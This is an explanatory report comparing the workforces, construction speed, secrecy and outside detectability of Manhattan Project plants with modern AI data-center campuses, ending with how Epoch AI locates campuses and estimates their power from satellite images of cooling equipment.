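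About half of the workers who quit or lost their jobs at Hanford had been there for four weeks or less, according to the Manhattan District. Summer temperatures reached 110°F, the nearest cities were far away, and dust storms were frequent. Departures rose so reliably in the two days after a storm that people called the dust "termination powder".

Three workers resigned for every one the contractors dismissed. Of those who resigned, 26 percent said they were ill and another 13 percent said a family member was. Working conditions were cited by 13 percent, living conditions by 7 percent and wages by only 2 percent. Some people may have found illness an easier reason to give than dislike of the place, so these figures probably understate how many left because of the conditions. Most of the dismissed workers had been absent too often.

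Monthly turnover at Oak Ridge was 17 percent among the workers who built the plants but only 6.6 percent among those who ran them. At those rates, a builder stayed about six months on average and an operator about fifteen. Operators had steadier work, and losing them did more harm because their replacements needed training.

Wellerstein counts about 610,000 hires across the entire Manhattan Project by the end of 1946. He estimates that about 485,000 of them were made before the war ended, nearly four times the peak workforce of 125,310. The number of individuals was somewhat smaller, since a person who left one site and later joined another could be counted twice.

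### How many people built and ran the Oak Ridge plants

The construction force at Oak Ridge peaked at 47,000 in April 1944, according to the Historical Marker Project's *Construction workers*. They were building Y-12, K-25 and the town at the same time. By August 1945, Oak Ridge's builders had worked 218 million hours, almost three-quarters more than Hanford's.

The Department of Energy writes that K-25 employed 12,000 workers, while the Historical Marker Project puts its construction force at nearly 25,000 in May 1945. The smaller figure most likely counts the people who operated the plant. The K-25 History Center's *Life in Happy Valley* says that employment at the site peaked in the same month at more than 36,000, close to the two figures' sum of about 37,000.

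K-25 had so many builders while it was already enriching uranium because contractors were still finishing parts of the plant and had broken ground for the K-27 annex in April. Construction and operation overlapped for many months because the Army put each section into use as soon as it was ready.

Y-12 had more than 22,000 workers at its peak in 1945, according to Y-12's *History*. That figure almost certainly covers the plant's whole staff, including the chemists, mechanics, guards and clerks, although the National Park Service describes all 22,000 as operating the calutrons. Most of these jobs disappeared soon after the war because K-25 could enrich uranium more cheaply. A large reduction in December 1946 left Y-12 with about 5,000 workers, and the number eventually fell to 1,600, according to another Y-12 source.

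Hanford's operators lived mainly in Richland, a government town inside the reservation. Contractors built the town in less than two years to house more than 17,000 people. That total included workers' families, so Hanford's permanent staff was much smaller than its construction force.

### Camps and towns

The Army had to house most of these people itself. Planners at Hanford first expected a much smaller construction force and thought that about half of it could live in nearby communities. A survey then found that those communities had room for only a few thousand workers. The old town of Hanford, which had a railroad and a few buildings that could serve as offices, became the center of the construction camp.

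Contractors started building the first barracks in April 1943 and were soon completing ten a week. Building the camp drew workers away from the plant, so in January 1944 the Army ordered ready-made plywood huts that slept ten people each, though some held eleven during the peak that June. The camp had eight mess halls, each as large as a football field, and schools, churches, a hospital and a theater. According to the Hanford Site, residents could eat as much as they liked for 67 cents a meal, and they ate 30,000 doughnuts a day.

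K-25 had two camps beside the plant. The larger, which residents called Happy Valley, housed 15,000 people, and Wheat Colony housed about 2,000. Many Happy Valley residents lived four or five to a hut 16 feet square with a coal stove. Another 19,000 people commuted to K-25 from Oak Ridge, Knoxville and smaller places, mostly by bus. Buses to the site carried 530,209 passengers in May 1945, which is about 28 trips per commuter, or nearly one a day, if that counts only inbound trips.

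The camps were segregated. Black husbands and wives could not live together at Happy Valley, and barbed wire surrounded the Black women's huts, which residents called "The Pen". Black workers could not bring their children to Oak Ridge until after the war, according to the K-25 History Center. Hanford also had separate barracks. The Army's Manhattan District, which was responsible for the camp, claimed that Black workers had asked for them.

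The Army designed the town of Oak Ridge for 13,000 people, but by the summer of 1944 it had 50,000. After Y-12's job cuts in 1946, the population fell to about 30,000. By 1947, contractors had taken apart or moved the K-25 camps, or found other uses for their buildings.

AI developers rarely have to build comparable housing for their workers. The crew of about 3,000 at Abilene was less than a tenth the size of K-25's at its peak, and could live in or near an existing city.

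### How long construction took

AI companies are building campuses about as quickly as the Army built its plants. The comparison depends on what counts as finished, so the table gives the endpoint for each site.

| Facility | Endpoint | Time from start of construction |
|---|---|---|
| S-50 | Plant built | 69 days |
| Colossus 1 | Site built | 122 days |
| K-25 power station | First turbine in service | About 10 months |
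| Y-12 | First useful output of enriched uranium | About 12 months |
| Hanford's first pile | First chain reaction | Nearly 16 months |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW of IT power | Under 16 months |
| K-25 | First enriched uranium | About 21 months |
| Stargate Abilene | 1.2 GW of capacity | About 2 years, as planned |

S-50 and Colossus 1 show how fast construction can go in favorable conditions. S-50 was a comparatively simple plant and could take its steam from K-25's existing power station. Colossus 1 reportedly took 122 days, a figure that Epoch AI repeats. xAI had heard that the job would take two years.

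According to ASCE, construction of Hanford's first pile started on June 7, 1943, and the chain reaction began on September 26, 1944. The Hanford Site says that workers designed and built the reactor in 11 months. The two accounts would agree only if the 11 months began around October 1943, several months after construction started.

Dates for AI campuses are less exact. Epoch AI usually dates the start of construction from the first visible land clearing or from permits. Without better evidence, it assumes a building begins operating 150 days after the roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. It counts a campus as reaching 1 GW on the earliest date with evidence for that capacity, though the campus's actual capacity may be higher by then.

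A comparable stage of construction took longer at K-25. Contractors poured the first concrete for its main buildings on October 21, 1943, and began putting up steel on January 19, 1944. The Army accepted the first of these buildings for operation on October 20, nine months after the steelwork began, according to the Manhattan District (1947). Installing the equipment was harder than putting up the frame, because air or moisture leaking into the pipes would have ruined the process. Workers had to clean the equipment, weld it and test it for very small leaks.

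According to Y-12, its builders completed 175 facilities in 18 months, including nine processing buildings, each with a footprint the size of a football field. Hanford's builders put up 554 buildings in 30 months and laid 386 miles of road and 158 miles of railroad. AI campuses need fewer kinds of building. Abilene has eight nearly identical buildings, so its contractors could repeat the same work with few changes.

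### Workers per megawatt

The wartime plants needed at least 30 times as many builders per megawatt as Abilene. The table below compares each site's peak construction workforce with its power capacity. It uses the nominal supply for Clinton, the planned electricity supply for Hanford and facility power for Abilene. For K-25 it adds K-27's estimated load of 120 MW to the main plant's design load of 193 MW, because the builders were working on both plants in May 1945.

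| Site | Builders | Power capacity (MW) | Builders per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, June 1944 | 45,090 | 100 | 450 |
| Clinton, April 1944 | 47,000 | 550 | 85 |
| K-25 and K-27, May 1945 | 25,000 | 313 | 80 |
| Stargate Abilene, July 2025 | 3,000 | 1,180 | 2.5 |

Hanford's figure is so high partly because the piles got their energy from uranium. They produced 750 megawatts of heat, and the site had 60 builders for each of those megawatts, somewhat fewer than K-25.

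The Abilene figure comes from a single month, and the crew may have grown later. Even if it had tripled, K-25 would still have had more than ten times as many builders per megawatt. The gap in hours worked is similar. Clinton took 218 million construction hours, or about 400,000 per megawatt of its nominal supply. If Abilene averaged 3,000 workers on 50-hour weeks for two years, it took about 13,000 hours per megawatt, or one-thirtieth as many.

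The Department of Energy forecasts 8,000 construction jobs at the Paducah AI complex, or roughly two to four per megawatt, in line with Abilene. That ratio uses an eventual capacity estimated from the complex's cost. Epoch AI puts Abilene's cost at $32 billion for construction and computing equipment, about $27 million per megawatt. At that price, the $100 billion planned for Paducah would buy about 3.7 GW. The budget may also have to cover a gas plant and batteries, so the range is perhaps 2 to 4 GW.

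The gap is far wider for the people who run the sites. Y-12 had 22,000 workers, or 110 for each of the 200 MW that the Army was setting aside for the plant in mid-1945. K-25 had 12,000, or 62 per megawatt of its design load. The 600 permanent jobs forecast for Paducah would be between 0.15 and 0.3 per megawatt, so K-25 had at least 200 times as many per megawatt. The Paducah site does not exist yet, and developers have good reason to make such forecasts generous. Even if the complex eventually employed ten times as many people as forecast, K-25 would still have had at least 20 times as many per megawatt.

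### Why the plants took so many people to build

Chips use a lot of power in a small space, which accounts for some of the difference in builders per megawatt. K-25's 25,000 builders came to about 570 per acre of its main building, although some of them were working on other structures. Abilene's 3,000 came to 34 per acre of its buildings. K-25 had about 17 times as many builders per acre as Abilene, compared with 32 times as many per megawatt.

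Building the towns explains only a small part of the difference in the number of builders. Richland cost about $49 million, or 14 percent of Hanford's total construction cost of $348 million. Without the town, Hanford would still have needed well over a hundred times as many builders per megawatt as Abilene.

Much of the remaining difference is work that Abilene's suppliers do off site. The Atomic Heritage Foundation gives K-25's cost as $512 million, or $6.5 billion in 2010 dollars, which is about $34 million per megawatt of design load. Abilene costs about $27 million per megawatt in more recent dollars. The two figures are of the same order, but Abilene has very few builders because most of its money goes to computing equipment. The people who make its chips, servers and cooling machines work in factories elsewhere, so the campus's headcount doesn't include them.

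Factories can also assemble and test Abilene's racks of chips before shipping them, leaving crews on site to put the racks in place and connect the power, cooling and data lines.

The wartime plants also bought a great deal from outside suppliers. DuPont issued about 47,000 purchase orders for Hanford's construction, and railroads brought in 40,000 carloads of material, an average of 54 a day for two years. At Y-12, the early work alone required 38 million board feet of lumber, according to Atomic Archive. But much of this was raw material or ordinary building supplies, which workers on site still had to turn into a plant.

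Hanford had few industrial shops nearby, and some of the parts were secret, so DuPont built its own shops on the reservation. Workers in one of them shaped, bored and tested the graphite blocks for the piles. Others made concrete pipe, fabricated steel plate or cut panels of Masonite, a dense wood-fiber board, for the radiation shields. Five plants mixed concrete. Each pile needed 29 holes for safety rods and nine for control rods, in addition to the holes for its tubes, and all of them had to line up accurately from block to block. According to the Manhattan District, the average worker in these trades was not skilled enough for the job, so DuPont also had to run training courses.

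Builders also had to start before engineers had finished inventing the plants. K-25 was one-third complete before anyone had a workable barrier, and at Y-12 construction went faster than engineers could produce blueprints. At Hanford, repeated design changes slowed construction of the buildings where workers would make and test uranium slugs. A change could mean tearing out finished work or leaving a crew idle. AI companies also redesign campuses during construction, as Microsoft did at Fairwater Wisconsin, but the equipment they install is already well understood.

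### Why the plants took so many people to run

Y-12 needed a large staff because people had to control its machines, called calutrons, by hand. At Berkeley, only scientists had operated calutrons. There were too few scientists to run a whole factory of these machines, so the Tennessee Eastman Corporation hired young women from the area, many of whom had just finished high school. They sat at control panels around the clock, watching meters and adjusting the current to keep each beam steady. Other workers periodically stopped the machines, opened them and removed the collected uranium.

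The women operators became known as the "Calutron Girls". To do the work well, each needed to know only what the meters should read and which control to turn if the readings changed, not the underlying physics. This made it possible to train thousands of people quickly and keep them from learning what the plant produced.

K-25 was closer to a modern automated plant. Its gas flowed continuously, and instruments monitored the pressures. Joe Dykstra, a former supervisor, recalled in an interview published in the Nuclear Museum's *The K-25 Plant* that he ran the whole U-shaped building with one foreman and five operators on each shift, who rode bicycles because the distances were so great. Dykstra may have been describing the plant some years after the war, when it was running smoothly, but his recollection suggests that monitoring the process took very few of K-25's 12,000 workers.

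Many of the others kept the plant clean, repaired it and prepared new sections for use. Women tested pipes for leaks, joined metal parts by brazing and checked that equipment was clean enough to install. Women with mathematical training worked as "calculators", first in New York and then at the plant. Each time a new section of K-25 was ready, they worked out by hand how the plants would perform in different combinations, and one chip at an AI campus could do all of their arithmetic in a tiny fraction of a second.

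The shifts also increased the number of workers. A week has 168 hours, so a post that somebody must always fill takes at least three and a half people working 48 hours each. An AI campus also has such posts, but far fewer. Software assigns work to the chips and can detect many failures, so the permanent staff mostly replace broken parts, maintain the power and cooling equipment and guard the site. The engineers who train the models can work hundreds of miles away.

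The wartime plants also depended on the cooks, bus drivers, teachers and shopkeepers who kept Oak Ridge and the camps going. The plants' headcounts do not include all of these people, so the figures of 110 workers per megawatt at Y-12 and 62 at K-25 leave out part of the labor the plants needed.

### Who knew what the sites were for

Very few of the people who built or ran the wartime plants knew they were helping to make an atomic bomb. The Army practiced compartmentalization, telling people only what they needed to know for their jobs. At Hanford, the rule covered visitors as well as employees, and as few people as possible were allowed to learn the full scope of the project, according to ASCE. Workers at K-25 learned only that they were part of a secret military effort. They had orders not to discuss their tasks or where on the site they worked, even with one another.

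High turnover made this policy more valuable. If every builder had known Hanford's purpose, tens of thousands of people would have left with the secret, many after only a few weeks. Instead, a departing carpenter could describe little more than large concrete buildings and a crowded camp. Recruiting on this scale also attracted attention and rumors, but recruiters could fill jobs without knowing what the plant would make.

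The Army often had to persuade outsiders that the work was important without explaining it. Local draft boards could draft the project's workers, and security rules limited what the Army could tell the boards about those workers' duties, so late in 1943 the Army invited board members to inspect the Hanford site. It also showed regional labor officials two secret letters from senior military leaders about the urgent need to staff the project. The officials could then give Hanford priority over other war work, though they knew little about its purpose.

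Dividing the work among companies also helped. At K-25, one company designed the plant, another built most of it and a third ran it. The main builder, the J. A. Jones Construction Company, awarded 64 subcontracts in the main plant and power station areas, according to the Manhattan District. Firms that poured foundations or laid water pipes did not need to know what would flow through the machinery, but the main contractors' senior engineers could not design a diffusion plant or a pile without understanding the process.

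AI campuses also bring together thousands of workers from many companies, and Epoch AI considers it hard to vet them all. But developers announce from the start that they are building AI data centers, and they often name the company that will use them. An electrician at Abilene can learn from the news that the campus serves OpenAI.

Far fewer people know what the chips are doing on a particular day. After a campus opens, outsiders often cannot tell who is using its computing power. Many people who work there may not know much more, since a technician can replace a failed server without learning which model it was training. The owner's staff may also know little if another company rents the chips. At Colossus 1, for example, Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep the details of its work from SpaceXAI, the competitor that owns the machines.

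## What outsiders could notice about the atomic plants

People who lived near the plants could tell, without being told by a worker, that the Army was building something very large. By early 1945 farmers, judges, editors, power engineers and members of Congress knew that the plants existed, and some could have guessed their size fairly well, but hardly any of them knew what the plants made.

### Land and the courts

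At Hanford the Army dealt with nearly 2,000 owners of 3,218 tracts, much of it in open court. At a hearing on May 4, 1943, landowners and their lawyers accused the War Department of unfair prices and high-pressure tactics, and local newspapers widely publicized the charges. In October 1944 Norman Littell, the assistant attorney general responsible for the government's land cases, attacked the Army's appraisals in a speech to the federal court.

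According to the Manhattan District, the Army planned to buy a core about 14 miles across, lease a ring about four miles wide around it, and restrict how owners used certain land beyond that. A careful reader of the court papers could also have guessed from this layout that the Army expected something dangerous at the center. The layout would not have identified the plant as atomic, because an explosives factory or a poison gas plant would also have needed empty land around it.

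The Army explained nothing, so a rumor spread among residents that DuPont wanted the land for itself and that the government was misusing its power to take private property. DuPont's name on workers' badges seemed to confirm this. The jurors who set compensation came from the same communities, and the Manhattan District believed that the rumor helped to raise the price of the land. The District later conceded that a short statement might have prevented the trouble. Without giving away anything important, the Army could have said that the government was buying land for a war plant and that DuPont was its contractor.

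### Workers, power, freight and water

Hanford recruited nationwide, so news of a huge project in the desert spread far beyond Washington State. Railroad staff and passengers could see where the recruits were going. A patient listener could have estimated the size of the workforce from what former workers said, but could not have worked out what the plant was for.

Engineers at the power agencies had better information. TVA knew that Clinton was its second-largest customer and that the load barely fell at night. At Hanford, the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sold power from the Columbia's dams, had high-voltage lines and a substation inside the reservation. A large, steady load suggests a continuous industrial process, but aluminum smelters also ran day and night on both systems during the war. An engineer who knew only the load could reasonably have thought either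 site was a metal works.

Hanford's freight was stranger, because the finished plant never shipped anything that a railroad worker would have noticed. Trains brought in material every day during construction, as they would to any building site, but an ordinary war factory would then have started shipping out shells or aircraft. A day's plutonium from Hanford's three piles, as solid metal, would have been about the size of a golf ball. The Army also made purchases harder to interpret. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* says that plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that none could easily work out what the plant did with them.

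Few people could have noticed the warm water from the piles. River traffic above the nearby town of Pasco had nearly ended before the Army arrived, and the Army took over the state ferry at Hanford. Farther downstream, the rise in the Columbia's temperature was much too small for a fisherman to feel.

To someone with good instruments and some knowledge of physics, however, the heat would have been the most revealing sign. Producing 750 MW of heat from coal would have taken about 2,550 tons a day, and trains were not delivering that much. A site that released so much heat without burning fuel or drawing a similar amount of electricity was almost certainly nuclear. Radioactive gases downwind would have been more direct evidence.

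### What reached the newspapers

American press censorship during the war was voluntary. On June 28, 1943, the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium, plutonium and several related subjects. Groves at first disliked the idea because every newsroom would learn from the request that the government was interested in these subjects. In a passage reproduced in *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*, he recalled that the list included decoy words to disguise its purpose, and that he came to think the request was essential.

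The censors argued that silence about hundreds of evictions and court cases at Hanford and Clinton would attract more attention than ordinary local stories would. Groves agreed to let nearby papers report on such matters, provided they said nothing about the plants' purpose or their links to other sites. His security staff eventually monitored about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines.

Information about two of the plants leaked to the press late in 1943. A *Washington Post* columnist wrote that a Senate committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State, reportedly one of the largest ever built from scratch, and the news services picked up the story. In Tennessee, several papers quoted Brigadier General Thomas Frazier, the head of the state's draft system, as saying that the Clinton Engineer Works was secretly producing a weapon that might end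 the war. The Office of Censorship had both stories withdrawn before they spread widely. The column revealed Hanford's existence and approximate cost. Frazier didn't mention Clinton's size, but he came much closer to revealing its purpose.

The most serious leak, according to *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013), was about Los Alamos, which had a small fraction of the plants' workforce. On March 13, 1944, the *Cleveland Press* published a story by Jack Raper, a columnist who had vacationed in New Mexico. Raper described a guarded "mystery city" of 5,000 to 6,000 people and named the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its director. Locals had told him that Oppenheimer was working on poison gas, explosives or a beam that could stop aircraft engines.

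The guess about explosives was very close, because Los Alamos had begun experimenting with explosives for the bomb in 1943, but the beam was a fantasy. Wellerstein argues that a spy could have learned a good deal from the story as a whole, because a theoretical physicist's name and reports of large explosions together suggested a particular kind of weapon. Groves prevented further coverage and considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

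Army investigators handled more than 1,500 leaks of project information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Most seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 the investigators found that Protestant ministers in the South were preaching about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The ministers did not know that the Tennessee plants were meant to produce uranium-235.

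### Curiosity in Congress

Members of Congress noticed the project mainly because of its size. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) wrote that constituents were telling members about it, which he thought was inevitable when a mysterious project employed 120,000 people and was short of labor. Members had heard rumors of waste and expensive housing, and they were growing impatient because nobody would give them official information.

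At first the War Department paid for the project out of general funds for Army engineering and war production. By early 1944 it expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, too much to hide easily, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson and two colleagues told the leaders of the House what the money was for. They briefed Senate leaders in June. The leaders kept most other members from finding out.

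Some members of Congress persisted. Harry Truman's Senate committee, which investigated waste in war spending, decided to visit the plant near Pasco, but the War Department refused to allow it. Representative Albert Engel of Michigan tried to inspect the project, but Patterson talked him out of it. In February 1945 Engel threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more.

Patterson proposed to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing, roads and industrial buildings. Outsiders could already see these parts of the project, so the figures would have answered complaints about waste without revealing what the plants made. Stimson eventually persuaded Engel not to object on the House floor. In May Engel and four other representatives spent two days at Clinton, with Groves as their guide, and returned satisfied that the Army had spent the money well.

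Officials in Washington may have known more than these inquiries suggest. Wellerstein, quoted in the History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*, thinks it was something of an "open secret" there that the Army was developing a new weapon using atomic energy.

### Why Germany and Japan missed the signs

Most of these signs were visible only to people in the United States, and Germany and Japan had very few agents there. The FBI had broken up the largest German spy ring in the country in 1941, before the Army chose a site in Tennessee. There were no satellites, and neither country flew reconnaissance aircraft over the plants. In early 1944 the committee that oversaw the Manhattan Project reported that it had found no Axis espionage against it, "although there have been suspicious indications". Spies might have gone undetected, but German physicists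 whom the Allies had interned in England were astonished to hear about Hiroshima, so Germany's experts, at least, had learned very little.

An enemy who heard about Hanford or Clinton would still have had to recognize their importance. The United States built many enormous war plants, many of them secret. Without some reason to suspect an atomic program, a German analyst would have found it hard to tell K-25 from a plant making explosives or synthetic rubber. Wellerstein believes that luck also mattered, because there were plenty of clues for someone to put together.

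On March 10, 1945, a Japanese balloon bomb interrupted production at Hanford. It had drifted across the Pacific and hit a transmission line between the Grand Coulee and Bonneville generating stations. The surge triggered the safety systems at all three piles and briefly shut them down. The Japanese did not know this had happened, because they had no way of seeing where their balloons landed.

### How the Soviet Union found out

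The Soviet Union learned about the project from people who worked on it. By February 1943 American counterintelligence knew that employees at Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley were passing information through Communist Party members to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. By early 1944 a Soviet agent trained as an engineer had made contacts at the Chicago laboratory that developed the pile. The Army had the suspects dismissed.

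Investigators did not detect the most damaging spies until after the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had earlier worked on the theory of gaseous diffusion in New York, so he could explain enrichment methods as well as the bomb's design. David Greenglass and Ted Hall also passed secrets from Los Alamos. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that the Army's internal history nevertheless concluded that prompt action had kept foreign agents from learning anything substantial. According to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *A Secrecy Sieve*, investigators caught 1,500 minor offenders, but nobody suspected the real spies.

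In this breach, scientists told Soviet agents what the project was for, so the agents did not have to find K-25 or measure its power supply. A program a tenth as large would have been just as exposed if it had employed the same people.

### The photograph from Sverdlovsk

In the 1950s, American analysts were trying to measure Soviet atomic plants from outside. The Soviet Union had put its nuclear facilities in ten closed cities that did not appear on maps, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*. But the plants still needed electricity, and their power lines had to connect to the rest of the country's grid.

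*The Decryption of a Picture* (1967), by Henry Lowenhaupt of the CIA's Nuclear Energy Division, describes one attempt to exploit this. In August 1958 his colleague Charles Reeves showed him a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok*. It showed the control room in Sverdlovsk where dispatchers ran the electric power system of the Urals, which had three of the atomic sites that most interested the CIA. Reeves had done similar work for the power company in Boston.

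A diagram on one wall of the room showed power stations, substations and the lines between them. Censors had covered the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the edges. The diagram had no scale, and its symbols were indistinct. At first, Reeves did not know how large an area it covered, which way was north, or whether the dots stood for generators, transformers or switches.

Reeves first recognized a long panel in the lower left corner of the photograph. The lines running from it matched a diagram of the connections at the Kama hydroelectric station, which a Soviet trade journal had published. According to Soviet publications, two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, so Reeves could follow those lines across the photograph to identify the substation and then its neighbors. In 1957, a British delegation had counted eight generators at one power station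 and five at another. The panels for those stations had eight and five dots, so the dots there probably stood for generators.

Reeves spent three more months on the details and another two on their implications. He used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, reports from 11 returned prisoners of war, and about 25 local photographs. Camera-carrying balloons that had drifted across the Soviet Union had photographed the strips cleared through the forest for power lines. He also found another copy of the *Ogonyok* picture that showed slightly more of the top, which let him infer that there was a large substation at Verkh Neyvinsk, where the CIA knew of a gaseous diffusion plant.

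Soviet sources described two power lines running south from a station at Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, but the photograph showed only one reaching the city. A Soviet anniversary book gave the length of the first line as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railroad from Nizhnyaya Tura, and it ended at Verkh Neyvinsk instead of Sverdlovsk. Both lines went to the diffusion plant there, and only one continued to Sverdlovsk.

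In April 1959 Reeves estimated the diffusion plant's power supply at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent. He estimated 150 MW, plus or minus 30 percent, for the plutonium site at Kyshtym, and up to 100 MW for an unidentified atomic complex near Nizhnyaya Tura.

That July a U-2, an American high-altitude spy plane, photographed two of the three sites. Lowenhaupt reports that the pictures confirmed most of the layout and that the estimate for the diffusion plant was about 10 percent too high. That would put actual use at about 910 MW, well within Reeves's margin. Analysts based this comparison on photographs rather than Soviet meter readings, so the test was good but not perfect. Clouds covered Kyshtym, so the plutonium estimate went unchecked.

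The photograph was much less useful for identifying a site's purpose. The CIA already knew that Verkh Neyvinsk enriched uranium, so it could interpret the figure of 1,000 MW there. It did not know what the complex near Nizhnyaya Tura did, and learning that the site used up to 100 MW did not help much. The complex turned out to assemble and store nuclear weapons.

Elsewhere in the Urals, analysts also had difficulty identifying who was using the electricity. In July 1961 the National Photographic Interpretation Center (1961) responded to a request to search an area south of Sverdlovsk for new industries that might explain a large power supply.

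### From electricity to enriched uranium

The CIA wanted power figures because, as Lowenhaupt put it, a plant's output of nuclear material is proportional to the electricity it uses. In gaseous diffusion, each stage needs a certain amount of pumping to achieve a certain amount of separation, so a plant with twice as many identical stages uses twice the power and does twice the separation work.

Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU), which take account of how enriched the product is and how much uranium-235 remains in the waste. Annual output is then:

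kilograms of product = kilowatt-hours used ÷ (kilowatt-hours per SWU × SWU per kilogram)

A plant drawing 1,000 MW all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. Mature American diffusion plants needed roughly 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU. Making a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent uranium-235 from natural uranium takes about 193 SWU if the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. Under those assumptions, the plant would produce about 18,000 kilograms a year. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

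| Assumption | Output of 90% uranium-235 (kg per year) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 MW, 2,500 kWh per SWU, 0.3% waste | 18,000 |
| 850 MW (Reeves's lower limit) | 15,000 |
| 1,150 MW (Reeves's upper limit) | 21,000 |
| 0.2% waste | 15,000 |
| 5,000 kWh per SWU | 9,000 |

The plant's efficiency matters far more than the remaining error in the power estimate. Reeves's margin of error changes the estimated output by 15 percent either way, but a plant half as efficient as assumed would produce half as much. Efficiency was also hard to judge from outside. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalled expecting a good aerial photograph of an atomic plant to greatly improve estimates of Soviet production, but interpreting one took months, partly because Soviet engineers had designed their own plants rather than copying American ones.

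The power supply also does not indicate what the uranium is for. The same separative work that yields 18,000 kilograms of bomb material could instead produce about 660,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4 percent for power reactors. The calculation is even less reliable for a plutonium site, because the electricity mostly pumps water and the amount of pumping depends on the reactor's design.

An analyst who estimated Clinton's uranium output from its electricity use could have badly overestimated it. TVA's figure for August 1945 was about 200 million kilowatt-hours. If the analyst had assumed that all of it went to an efficient diffusion plant, the formula would have given about 415 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium that month, enough for six Hiroshima bombs. The real bomb contained about 64 kilograms, nearly everything the Oak Ridge plants had produced by late July. Most of Clinton's electricity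 was going to Y-12's calutrons, which used far more of it per gram separated than an efficient diffusion plant would have.

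## How AI campuses are found and measured from outside

Charles Reeves spent more than five months estimating the power supply of Soviet atomic plants from a photograph of a control room. Researchers who measure AI campuses have much better evidence. They can buy sharp satellite images, American companies have to file plans with local governments, and developers announce many of their sites. Epoch AI uses all three sources and often estimates a campus's electricity use by counting the machines that remove its heat.

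### Finding a site

Epoch AI usually finds candidate sites through company announcements, news reports, social media, other organizations' databases and its own earlier list of chip clusters. Abilene was already on that list, and the researchers found Amazon's data centers in Mississippi through *The New York Times*.

When a news report names only the county, the researchers search the area by hand in Google Earth and in free Sentinel-2 satellite images for freshly cleared land. In Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large clearing and recognized its buildings as the same design as those at an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. If they cannot find a site this way, they use AI tools to search for documents that might give its address, such as permit applications.

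Looking for one campus sometimes leads to others. While searching New Albany, Ohio, for part of Meta's Prometheus campus, the researchers came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

Sentinel-2's free satellite images have pixels ten meters wide, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. One of Abilene's 11-acre buildings fills about 445 pixels, enough to show when builders clear the ground and put on the roof, but a cooling fan is smaller than one pixel. The researchers therefore use the free images to date construction and buy sharper ones, for a few hundred to several thousand dollars each, to study the equipment.

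Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, up from 44 percent in September. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* put the figure at 15 percent in November 2025. Epoch AI calculates this share by comparing the capacity at the sites it has found with the total capacity of the AI chips that manufacturers have sold. Both numbers are estimates, so the true coverage could be from 30 to 79 percent.

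The missing half may not be hidden, because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024. It also thinks it has missed many data centers below 100 MW, which together could make up a significant share of the total.

### Recognizing a data center

From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or a factory, with a large, flat and often pale roof. Epoch AI distinguishes them by looking for three kinds of equipment together:

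- Cooling equipment, which usually appears as rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the building.
- Backup generators, which are smaller rectangular units in a row along the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks.
- A substation, which in the United States usually looks like a gray slab covered with metal boxes and cables.

Many factories have one or two of these, but few have all three in such quantities. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

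Substations are harder to recognize in some countries. Chinese developers often put them inside plain rectangular buildings, and developers in hot places such as the United Arab Emirates may do the same to control the equipment's temperature. A substation beside a data center may also serve other customers.

### From fans to megawatts

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media that the group focuses on cooling because power is the first thing it wants to know and often the hardest to find documents about. It can then use the power figure to estimate computing capacity and cost.

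Researchers first identify the type of cooling machine, then count the machines and the fans on each. They need images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less to count the fans reliably. A statistical model then estimates how much heat each machine can remove from the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the machine takes up. Epoch AI built the model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Two formulas turn the result into power:

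IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment must also remove. It is between 1 and the peak PUE.

For Google's Omaha building, for example, the model gives the seven cooling towers a combined capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW each. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, so the cooling overhead must be between 1 and 1.2. Dividing the cooling capacity by the midpoint, 1.1, gives an IT power of 191 MW, and multiplying that by 1.2 gives a facility power of about 230 MW.

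This is the most the towers could support. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole Omaha site implies that the building needs less than half as much, so counting cooling machines can greatly overstate a building's power if the owner has installed spares.

### How far off the estimates can be

Epoch AI has learned the true cooling capacity of equipment in two cases, and the model's estimates were nearly perfect in both. In other cases, Epoch AI compared the model's results with another figure, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, and the results were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. This range probably understates the error to expect at a new site, because the largest error was higher before Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference figures.

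Based on manufacturers' specifications, a cooling machine could remove twice as much heat as the model predicts, or half as much, depending on how the owner runs it. Epoch AI has not seen an error that large in practice, and it expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

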